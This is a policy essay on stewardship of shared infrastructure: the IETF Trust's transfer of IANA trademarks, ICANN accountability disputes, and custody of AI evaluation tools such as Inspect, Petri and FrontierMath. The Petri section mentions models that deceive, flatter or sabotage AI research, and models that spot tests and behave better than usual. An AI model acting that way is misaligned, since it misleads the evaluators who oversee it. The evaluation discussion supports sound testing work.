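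On 30 September 2016 ICANN transferred the IANA trademarks and domain names to the IETF Trust, which already held rights in the IETF's technical documents. The Trust licensed them back to ICANN, with permission for PTI to use them. A Community Coordination Group advises the Trust and has three members each for names, numbers and protocol parameters. Each of these three communities can have the Trust end the licence for its own service, so that a new operator can use the name.

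Under American law, a trademark owner can lose the mark if it lets others use it without checking the quality of their work. In the agreements, the Trust, which owns the IANA trademarks, therefore asks the three communities to watch how the operator uses the IANA name and report problems to it.

The Trust was also closely tied to one of the three communities, the IETF. The planners accepted this because the coordination group would have contractual rights over what the Trust did, although those rights were useful only if the group paid attention.

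### The dispute over the transfer

In December 2022 the IETF Trust's leaders set up a Delaware non-profit, the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation, to replace the Trust, partly because a corporation's directors could get insurance. The trustees became the corporation's directors, and the bodies that had chosen them would keep choosing their successors.

In July 2024 the Trust's chair, Glenn Deen, admitted in a letter to the coordination group (CCG) that the Trust had already transferred the American IANA trademarks to the new corporation along with the IETF's own, though it had not yet transferred the domain names. *IETF Trust Restructuring & Transfer of IANA Intellectual Property* (Shatan, 2024) reproduces the letter. The Trust had reread the 2016 agreement and found a clause forbidding any transfer "without the prior written approval of the CCG". Deen apologised and asked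 for approval.

The group was badly prepared to respond. One of its members, Christopher Wilkinson, wrote in the email thread *IETF IPMC* (2025) that the group's mailing list had hardly been used since 2016. The group had no rules of procedure and, according to Crépin-Leblond, had never held the first meeting, where it was supposed to adopt them.

ICANN's advisory committee for ordinary users supported the transfer but called the failure to seek approval "regrettable", in a letter that Housley (2025) circulated as *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws*. The committee added that the Trust had then failed to keep enough rights to support its licences to ICANN. In the same discussion, Carpenter (2025), who had signed the original trust agreement in 2005, argued that the group's approval was not required, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the clause. Levine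 (2025), who was a trustee or director during the change, called looking after the IANA property "a huge time sink" and wanted to pass it to someone who wanted it.

The requirement for approval still gave the group some influence. Crépin-Leblond argued in the 2025 thread that it was the only leverage the names community had over the new corporation. In December 2025 the corporation changed its bylaws to fix what one member, Greg Shatan, called the "showstoppers". *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that the group then drafted a letter of consent recording its disappointment, and that Wilkinson abstained. Shatan suggested that the group start meeting regularly and sort out its procedures.

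Lawyers' drafts of five agreements that would replace the Trust with the corporation in the 2016 contracts began to circulate in February 2026. In a submission that April, Crépin-Leblond, a former chair of ICANN's committee for ordinary users, urged ICANN's board not to sign them. The objections were that nobody had assessed the corporation as carefully as Sidley had assessed the Trust, that directors have different legal duties from trustees, and that the terms of the underlying transfer were not attached. Crépin-Leblond also said that one person appeared to have signed a temporary licence for both the Trust and the corporation.

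Crépin-Leblond presented these as matters to investigate, not as legal findings. The objection about legal form is the strongest, because the 2016 safeguards were written for a trust. The complaint about missing consent is weaker, since the clause Deen quoted allows a transfer with the group's written approval, and the new agreements state that the group consented. Crépin-Leblond replies that the agreements contain no proof of what the group agreed to.

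*Update to Recognize the IETF IPMC as the IETF Trust Successor* (Deen, 2026) describes bylaws that require the corporation's board to elect the people its nominating bodies choose. The board also cannot weaken a body's right to nominate unless that body's own director agrees. These protections help the IETF keep control of the corporation, but they do less for the numbers and names communities, which still have to rely on the coordination group.

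In July 2026 the IETF reported that the IANA property would be transferred once all parties had signed. The five regional registries and the IETF's administrative company had signed, but the update did not mention a signature from ICANN. As of early June, ICANN's published correspondence included no reply to Crépin-Leblond's letter.

None of this appears to have interrupted IANA's work, but the people meant to supervise the Trust did not notice its mistake until the Trust told them. Keeping the name away from the operator was sensible, and would matter most if somebody had to replace PTI. For the first eight years, almost nobody monitored the arrangement because it mattered so little.

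### Technical reliability

The second five-year review, in 2025, found that PTI worked reliably and efficiently and that its performance gave no reason to change the structure, according to BTW Media. Its four recommendations covered clearer contract terms, transparency and the timing of reviews. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* records that the board approved all four in September 2025 and that they later received the highest priority.

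The service targets cover Verisign as well as PTI. Verisign has to keep the system for changing the names list available, publish the list on schedule, and make normal and emergency changes within set times. It reports to ICANN every month. Before the government left, ICANN and Verisign ran the new system alongside the old one for 90 days to check that both produced identical lists. In 2018, ICANN completed the first change of the main cryptographic key that protects the names list, and it later coped with the surge in internet use during the pandemic.

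This record shows that the service could continue without a government customer. It does not prove that the new oversight made PTI reliable, because much the same team did the work before 2016, and did it well enough that the government had no pressing reason to replace them.

The reviews also have gaps. In a comment on the 2025 review, Crepin-Leblond (2025) pointed out that the agreements on the IANA trademarks do not get the same scrutiny as PTI's performance. Reviewers can therefore find PTI's service excellent and still miss a problem with the trademarks, which a successor would need.

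### Legal accountability

Drazek and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the community had not yet been worried enough to use any of the Empowered Community's powers. They took this as a sign of careful design, and argued that the powers' existence had encouraged the board to work constructively with the community's groups. They know the system well, but they were judging their own work, and Drazek worked for Verisign, which has large contracts with ICANN.

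Unused powers could equally mean that the groups find them too hard to use. The lawyer Rosenzweig (2021) concluded in *The IANA Transition at Five*, mainly from three commercial disputes, that ICANN had become insular and that its stakeholders had little influence over it. Rosenzweig had urged the Senate to try out the new structure before making the change permanent, and has had clients with interests in the domain name system.

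The most prominent dispute was over .org, the domain that many charities use. The Internet Society, a non-profit, owned the registry and agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, an investment firm linked to several former ICANN insiders. Ethos planned to borrow $360 million for the purchase, and charities feared it would raise prices or cut services to repay the debt. ICANN had removed the price cap on .org the year before, despite objections from more than 3,000 commenters.

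More than 800 non-profits opposed the sale, along with ICANN's own committee for ordinary users. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises charities based in the state, wrote to ICANN questioning whether the sale was lawful. The board rejected the sale fifteen days later. Rosenzweig thought that the opposition would probably have failed without the letter. Nobody can be sure, because the board was already under heavy pressure, but the timing suggests that the letter influenced its decision.

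In early 2020 ICANN consulted the public on an agreement letting Verisign raise the wholesale price of .com domain names by 7 per cent in each of four years out of six, or about 31 per cent in all. It received more than 9,000 comments, over 98 per cent of them opposed. Some came from speculators who own large numbers of domain names, but many came from ordinary owners. ICANN's staff finished summarising the comments on 26 March, and its chief executive announced the next day that the agreement would go ahead.

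ICANN defended itself by saying that regulating .com prices was the US government's job. This was partly right, because the Commerce Department has a separate agreement with Verisign and had agreed in 2018 to end a price freeze. But the government had also said it expected ICANN to protect the public's interest in .com prices, so each could leave the job to the other. ICANN also gets a fee for each .com registration, and Verisign had agreed to give it $20 million over five years for work on internet security. This money gave ICANN a reason to stay on good terms with Verisign, though it does not prove that Verisign bought the decision. Verisign sent notice of another price increase in April 2026.

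In the third dispute, a losing bidder forced ICANN to explain itself to an independent panel. In 2016 Nu Dotco won the right to run .web with a bid of $135 million, and it emerged that Verisign had secretly paid for the bid. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this broke the auction rules. In May 2021, nearly five years after the auction, the panel ruled that ICANN had violated its own bylaws by failing to deal with the complaint, and ordered it to pay more than $1.1 million in costs. The panel left ICANN to decide who should have .web.

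The record is therefore stronger evidence that ICANN is legally accountable than that it is accountable to its users. In the .org and .web cases, the effective pressure came from a state official and an arbitration panel. Both were available before the transition, although ICANN strengthened the panel process in 2016. Afilias could afford years of litigation, but the thousands of people who objected to .com prices could only submit comments.

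### Political acceptance

Some governments never accepted that a private body should run IANA, and some would still rather have a treaty organisation do it. At a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, countries argued over a resolution that would have encouraged more government control of internet policy. The conditions the United States set for the transition in 2014 ruled out a treaty organisation, so the transition could not settle the argument.

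The end of the contract did not remove ICANN from American law either. In a working group that closed in 2018, Brazil and several other governments argued that an organisation serving the whole world should not be subject to one country's courts. They wanted it to have legal immunity or to move abroad. Their objection had a practical basis, because American sanctions can restrict ICANN's dealings with companies in countries such as Iran. Complete immunity would have made ICANN more neutral between countries, but also harder for anyone to hold to account. California's attorney general, for example, could not have intervened over .org.

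Rosenzweig had also feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence through their seat in the Empowered Community, but concluded after five years that they had not. Governments make up one of the Community's five groups, which is not enough to control ICANN or to satisfy the governments that wanted control.

The strongest political test came in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and had no power to impose sanctions. Its independence made the refusal easier to defend, because under the old arrangement American officials would have had to approve such a change, and many countries would have seen any answer as American policy.

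Much of ICANN's acceptance still comes from the lack of a practical alternative. Any country can set up its own list of names, but its citizens and businesses would lose reliable contact with everyone who used the common one. In 2019, Russia passed a law providing for a national domain name system that could work if the country were cut off from the global internet. Other countries have not adopted that system as a rival to ICANN's.

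## Who holds AI evaluation suites

Anyone can copy ICANN's lists without harming them. Much of an AI evaluation suite can also be copied safely, but some suites contain secret questions, which lose most of their value once the companies under test have a copy. A government that hands over a suite may therefore need different stewards for different parts of it.

### The parts of a suite

Britain released the testing software Inspect in 2024. According to its guide, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a test that runs on it has three components. One is a dataset, which lists the questions, each with the right answer or guidance for marking. One example uses short stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room, and the task is to say where somebody will look for them.

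A solver puts each question to the model, and may tell it to reason step by step or give it tools. A scorer then marks the answer, and can check for an exact match or use a second model. The guide uses a second model for these stories because the answers tend to be long. Each run also produces a log of what the model did.

| Part | What it contains | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running software | Code that questions the model and gives it tools | Updates to other software break it |
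| Test questions | Questions or tasks, with answers | They leak, contain errors or become too easy |
| Scoring rules | Code or a second model that does the marking | They give points for wrong answers or for cheating |
| Past results | Scores, settings and logs | Missing settings make old and new scores impossible to compare |
| Name | What people cite when they report a score | Two versions circulate under one name |

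### How a suite decays

AI tests age faster than a fire-test furnace, which can stay useful for decades if somebody maintains it. This is partly because AI tests rely on other people's software. Arcadia Impact, which used to maintain the Inspect Evals test collection, reported that some tests stopped working when software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, moved to version 4.0.0. Others kept running but behaved differently, which is worse because nobody may notice. Inspect itself also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's version list shows ten releases between 3 and 26 September 2026.

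Scoring can be faulty from the start. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report from eight months of work on Inspect Evals that researchers often publish tests with buggy code or leave out settings, such as the one that controls how random a model's answers are. Their volunteers rebuilt each test and checked that leading models scored within 5 per cent of the published result. Larger differences were fairly common, and somebody had to investigate each one.

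Even this check was expensive, so volunteers often ran only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or as many as $100 would pay for. Suppose a correct copy of a test should give a score of 60 per cent, and a volunteer runs 100 of its questions. If the tolerance is five percentage points either way, chance alone will put the result outside it about a quarter of the time. A steward with more money for computing would have fewer false alarms and miss fewer real faults.

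Test questions also leak. If they are on the internet, a developer may accidentally train a model on them, and the model's score then partly measures memory. Even a test that hasn't leaked can become too easy to separate the best models. Abbas and colleagues therefore favoured tests that were still hard for the leading models.

### Why past results need a keeper

A steward that keeps only headline scores loses much of the information in a test. Suppose that model A gets 620 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 600, so A is ahead by 2 percentage points. If the steward has only these totals, it has to treat the two results as independent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

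SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

which is about 2.2 points here. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 6.3 points, so A's lead could easily be luck.

If the steward has kept the answer to every question, it can compare the models question by question. Let d be the difference between their scores on one question, and N the number of questions. The standard error becomes

SE = SD(d)/√N

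where SD(d) is the standard deviation of these differences. Suppose that only A was right on 50 questions, only B was right on 30, and the two did equally well on the rest. The standard error falls to about 0.9 points, and the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.7, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. Abbas and colleagues recommend this second method. It is hard to apply to old models without the logs, because companies withdraw models from service and nobody outside can then run the test again.

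Past results are also scattered among companies, governments and researchers, who record them in different ways. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, a 400-member group called the EvalEval Coalition has built a common format for them, which the US government's AI testing centre has adopted. A $63,000 grant is paying for a public dashboard of the results.

### Why code and secret questions need different custody

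Extra copies make an evaluation suite's code less likely to be lost, but its secret questions more likely to leak. If each of *k* holders independently has a chance *q* of losing its copy over ten years, the chance of losing every copy is *q*^*k*. If *q* is instead each holder's chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 20 per cent, going from one holder to five cuts the risk of losing every copy from 20 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but raises the risk of a leak from 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

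Open code also gets better as more people use it, because they find faults and send in corrections. A lost copy of the code is easy to replace, but once a test question leaks, the steward has to write a new one, and scores on it may not be comparable with scores on the old one.

Bailey, of Inspect Evals, suggested that anyone planning to publish a test first ask whether it would matter if AI companies trained their models to do well on it. That might be a good outcome for a test of moral reasoning, but perhaps not for a test of advanced mathematics.

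Even a careful steward has trouble keeping its tests secret. Most outsiders test a commercial model by sending questions to its maker's computers, so the company receives the questions each time. The steward can rely on the company's promise not to keep them or, if the company agrees, run the model on computers the company does not control. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to use secret tests without risking a leak, and called for a trusted central arrangement. They also warned that a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread any mistakes in its tests to everyone using them.

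### Who controls Inspect

JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). In May 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said she had cleared the software for open release (OpenUK, *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform*, 2024). Allaire also founded Meridian Labs, which Anthropic lists as Inspect's home.

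The government still holds most of the formal assets. The guide is on the institute's website, and the code is in a government account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The account name uses the initials of a business department that the government abolished in 2023. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, so owning the original gives the government little power to stop others from using it.

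Control over releases rests at least partly with an individual. PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software, lists Inspect and Inspect Evals among the 15 projects on Allaire's personal account. Such an account can normally publish new versions of its projects, and thousands of users may install one without reading the code. Other people may have the same rights, and nothing suggests that anyone has misused them. But a government that wanted to take back sole control of Inspect would have to change these permissions as well as settle the legal ownership.

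Meridian also writes software that works with Inspect and keeps it under its own name. Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents* covers one such program, Scout, which helps researchers examine what a model did during a test. Scout's code is in Meridian's account, not the government's. According to the UK AI Security Institute, other extensions come from the institute itself, Arcadia Impact, Hugging Face and several research groups. Inspect's users may therefore come to depend on a set of tools that no single organisation controls.

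The institute can easily afford its share of the work, as it reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Small grants have also helped. One grant-funded programmer reported in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* that they had planned two months of work, stayed for seven and made 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects. It is less clear who pays for Meridian's part. A June 2026 post about Inspect by the UK AI Security Institute describes no agreement with Meridian, and Anthropic's announcement about Meridian does not name the organisation's funders or directors.

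If the institute closed, Inspect would probably survive, because the code is public and its creator already has an organisation that could take it over. The institute's private tests would be harder to save. A future government might move them to another department, lock them away or delete them, and outsiders might never know what had been lost. Founders Pledge wrote that political support for Britain's AI safety infrastructure had weakened.

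Organisations that adopt Inspect also give up some control. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* listed the drawbacks before the company switched. New features would take longer because someone else would set priorities, and moving its existing tests might take weeks. Apollo accepted these drawbacks partly because it wanted the field to settle on a common framework. Sharing one makes results easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect can then affect both a government test and an independent check of it.

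### The funding gap at Inspect Evals

A different team looks after the tests that run on Inspect. The collection began in May 2024 as a few examples, and in November the institute launched it as a project with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). From January 2025 the institute paid Arcadia to manage it.

By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests, and the British and American governments were both using it. Arcadia Impact had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff on the project. It asked the institute to fund 3.0 and received enough for 1.2. The institute's budget was tight. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November, and 20 per cent value-added tax now came out of that sum.

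Arcadia had promised to answer bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering to do this more than 80 per cent of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these figures, although the engineers' listed hours suggest they are weekly. The estimate included no time for urgent requests or growth.

The shortage affected government testers as well as volunteers. Eight staff from the British and American institutes sent detailed feedback, and a common complaint was that they could not trust a test without checking it themselves. Arcadia said some tests crashed, and others gave wrong results because tools were badly configured or nobody had noticed a model cheating. Several organisations were probably each paying staff to find the same faults, which cost more in total than fixing each fault once.

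Arcadia asked for $50,000, which would bring its budget for the three months to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time staff. It got the money through Manifund, a website where donors let selected people hand out grants. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over.

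At that rate the collection would have cost about £360,000 a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of the institute's current budget. The institute may have had good reasons to spend the money elsewhere, since it had to build tests that nobody else could. But its own staff used the collection, and one called it core to their work. As with CVE, many people relied on something inexpensive, but no single user had enough reason to pay for all of it.

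### What has happened to Inspect Evals since

The maintainers have tried to reduce the work as well as raise money. They stopped taking new tests into the collection on 8 May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Researchers now keep each new test in their own account and add an entry to a public register showing where to find it. The more than 120 older tests remain in the collection.

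The maintainers said keeping everything in one package had become unsustainable. Two tests might need different versions of the same program, so an update that repaired one could break the other. Checking every submission carefully also took too much time. Under the new system, each test installs separately, and most quality checks only inform users and don't keep a test off the register.

This should work well for tests whose authors look after them. But a doctoral student may publish a test, graduate and never return to it. The register's four technical requirements include fixing the exact version of any outside data, but none obliges the author to keep the test online or repair it. The register could therefore replace the old collection's one overworked steward with hundreds, many of whom have stopped paying attention.

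The current maintainer, Generality Labs, also accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the log of a run that shows it. The November 2026 release notes do not mention who pays Generality Labs, and they still list the UK institute as the author. The collection has survived a funding gap and a change of maintainer, but it is no longer one place where the same team checks every test.

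### Petri: a transfer from a company

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and had used it to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Because Petri came from a model developer, moving it to a new organization mattered more for its independence than for its survival. In Petri, an auditor model sets up situations that might lead the model under test to deceive, flatter or help with something harmful, and a judge model reads and scores the transcripts. Britain's institute has also used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

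Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). It compared the move with its earlier donation of a technical protocol to the Linux Foundation. The institute's red team, which looks for ways around a model's safeguards, now works on Petri with Meridian, according to documentation quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place*.

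The transfer makes Petri more independent. Anthropic no longer decides alone which situations Petri includes or how the judge scores them, so a rival has less reason to suspect that the tests favour Claude. But Meridian inherited a design made by Anthropic's staff and fellows. If they overlooked some kind of bad behaviour, Petri won't test for it until somebody adds a test. Meridian's independence also depends on who funds it, which matters more now that it looks after a tool for judging the largest AI companies.

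Models can often tell from small oddities that they are in a test, and may then behave better than usual. Petri's third version has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the same instructions and surrounding software that a company gives the model in practice. But because Petri is open, companies can study its test situations, and models may learn to recognise them. An outside steward may need to keep some situations secret even if it publishes all of the code.

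A neutral steward can also shut down. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent safety research, began in 2023 with money from AI companies and charities. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit unrelated to Meridian Labs, managed it at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest AI companies, then took over management, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Researchers kept receiving money, but the companies' own association now runs a fund for independent work on their products.

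### Singapore's foundation

Singapore openly gave companies a role in stewarding its AI testing tools. In June 2023 its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation, a wholly owned non-profit, to look after open-source software for testing AI. The foundation's first leading members included the regulator, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and they helped set its direction. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a set of tools for testing large language models.

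This arrangement makes it much clearer than Inspect's does who owns the steward and who has a say in it. The regulator can presumably change the foundation's leadership or close it. The companies may contribute more because they have influence, and they know where testing is difficult in practice. But some also sell AI models, and membership gives them a chance to steer the foundation away from tests that would embarrass them. This matters less while the tools are optional and anyone can add to them. It would matter more if Singapore required products to pass the foundation's tests before sale.

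### FrontierMath: a company that owned the questions

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath to test models on very difficult mathematics. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored more than 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the best earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who had written questions then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

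OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch was preparing to check results independently. Epoch could test any model and publish the scores. But its contract had limited what it could say about OpenAI's role, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, as Epoch admitted in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

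OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no good evidence that it did. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. This result shows how little an outsider could conclude from OpenAI's own figure, but it does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the December test and may have had less computing time for each problem.

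OpenAI's access gave it an advantage even if it kept its promise. Staff who can read the problems know which kinds of mathematics the test covers, and may improve a model in those areas without training on the problems themselves. Rivals could not do the same. The agreement also benefited the public, because it produced 300 expensive problems that might not otherwise have existed. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI.

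Most of Epoch AI's money now comes from outside the AI companies. Its *Our funding* lists about $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for the volunteer programme at Inspect Evals. This funding makes both projects less dependent on AI companies but leaves them exposed if that one donor changes its mind.

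AI companies are still involved with FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for an audit of its data in 2026, and Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate a mathematical system on the test. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures. It discloses all of this and promises to disclose any sponsorship, and any access to data that a company receives. Mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath in 2024 did not have such information when they decided to take part.

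### Public custody in the United States

The American government's own testing centre has had a much less settled year than Epoch. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, has been filling in.

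The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI safety had stopped. In November, two former officials said anonymously that the government had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that a closer link with the President could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Both could happen. But because the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its findings have changed, which makes the reporting line more worrying.

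Politicians had already influenced what the centre and its parent test. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tasks from the government's AI policy, including testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. NIST also had to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its own laboratories, and censorship in a widely used model is worth measuring. The danger is that the government can also use this power to prevent some models from being tested.

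The halt at the centre did not extend to the rest of NIST. In July 2026 NIST started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Under the plan in NIST (2026), researchers supply a task and test data that nobody else can see, developers supply their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. In August NIST released a draft method for designing evaluations and asked for public comments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

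This arrangement suits tests with secret questions, because the questions can stay where they are while the models are brought to them. NIST has promised to protect both the data and the models under federal rules for sensitive unclassified information. A small research group can also learn how several leading models perform on its data without paying to build its own testing laboratory.

So far the programme is tiny. It began with results from one model on three tests, which cover quantum dots (very small semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on other tasks. Taking part is voluntary, and a company with a valuable model may be reluctant to let a copy leave its computers. None of the first three tests measures whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control. These tests are a useful trial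 of the custody arrangements, but they can't yet replace the centre's missing reports.

The government has another programme for dangerous abilities, but it is classified. In a June 2026 order, the president told security agencies to measure how well models can hack. A developer that takes part may have to let the government use a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before the model's first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the capability threshold and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out.

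A published hacking test could help attackers, but secrecy prevents anyone outside the agencies from finding the agencies' mistakes. The Federation, a science policy non-profit, proposes that federally funded research centres, including one that MITRE runs, check the agencies' work. The centres' staff can already handle secret material. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the agencies they would check, and the CVE scare showed how vulnerable MITRE is to a late decision by its sponsor.

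### Private auditors under public supervision

Two American proposals would combine private testers with public oversight. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to argue for outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, sets out how the audits could work.

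Private auditors would get access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do the work the third and fourth levels require.

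A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit company accounts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would both accredit auditors and assign them to companies, using fees from companies that choose to join. This would stop a company from picking a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one. Some evidence for the idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more truthfully after an experiment assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central fund.

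The optional fee is the weakest part of this plan. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that gets a bad result can leave, much as donors to the accounting standards board could give less before 2002. As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of companies that sell AI to the government. That would work only if the government refused to buy even popular models from unaudited companies.

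Government supervision also brings back the problem at CAISSI. The Federation cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, which gave the President more control over federal commissions, as a reason to use private auditors. But its clearinghouse would itself be a federal body that decides which auditors may work and where. A President who disliked an auditor's findings might be able to replace the clearinghouse's leaders, who could then withdraw the auditor's accreditation or stop sending it work. A private board would be harder to pressure this way, but only slightly if it needed official approval for every standard. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting oversight board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate dropped the plan.

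There may not be enough good auditors either. People who can find hidden faults in an advanced model are scarce, and AI companies pay them very well. If the law required dozens of audits next year, inexperienced firms might take the work and rely on checklists. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and want strict limits on staff moving between AI companies and auditors. Such limits would protect auditors' independence but make it harder for them to recruit people who know how the companies work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI or insure against its failures, and those organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. They may still be right about the need, but outsiders should have a say in how much auditing the law requires.

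Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model or its safeguards within days of an inspection, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when the conditions behind it no longer hold. Someone would have to monitor for such changes, which is expensive and gives the auditor lasting access to the company's systems. Companies can reasonably object to this access, because a thief who broke into the auditor's systems might learn several companies' secrets.

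Having many auditors would also make secret tests more likely to leak. If each held a copy of the same questions, a leak from any of them would spoil the test for all. The auditors could write their own questions instead, but then two companies' results would be hard to compare. It would be safer for one public or non-profit body to hold the shared questions and run them for every auditor, as NIST's new programme does for researchers. The auditors could then spend their time on matters that no fixed test can settle, such as whether a company ignored warnings from its own staff.

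## Who holds safety standards

Auditors of AI companies need an agreed standard to judge them against. In most industries, private committees write such standards, and governments give them legal force by citing them. Governments get expert work they would struggle to do themselves, but someone else then owns part of the law and may charge for copies or stop updating it.

### From committee to law

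ASTM International, an American non-profit that publishes standards for materials and products, follows a fairly typical procedure. A small group of volunteers, mostly engineers whose employers pay for their time, writes a draft. A subcommittee votes on it, and then the full committee does. At the full committee, at least 90 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. Anyone who votes no must explain why in writing, and the committee must either change the text or vote that the objection is unpersuasive. Members can appeal, but the review mainly covers whether the committee followed its rules, not technical questions. ASTM reviews each standard every five years and withdraws it if the committee has not renewed it by the end of the eighth year.

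These rules make it hard for one company to force a text through, since eleven votes against it out of a hundred can block it. They do less to prevent unequal attendance. A large manufacturer can pay staff to sit on dozens of committees for years, while a consumer group may not be able to afford to send someone to one.

A published standard binds nobody until a contract or law refers to it. An American agency can name a particular edition in a regulation, which gives that edition the same force as the regulation. A later edition has no force until the agency amends the regulation.

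In the European Union, the European Commission asks for a standard, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can usually meet the law in some other way, but they would then have to prove that their product complies, so most manufacturers follow the standard. As with American grid standards, the public authority, here the Commission, can refuse a text but cannot rewrite it.

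### The Pentagon gives up its specifications

The US military used to write its own specifications for much of what it bought. One contract for chocolate-chip cookies ran to 700 pages, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) noted that the Pentagon had been trying to rely less on such specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success.

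On 29 June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, ordered officials to justify using military specifications, where previously they had to justify departing from them. His order, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), required officials buying a new system to specify how it should perform and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they had to use a private standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. Perry wanted access to commercial technology as well as lower prices. The order exempted the director of naval nuclear propulsion, who continued to choose the standards for the Navy's reactors.

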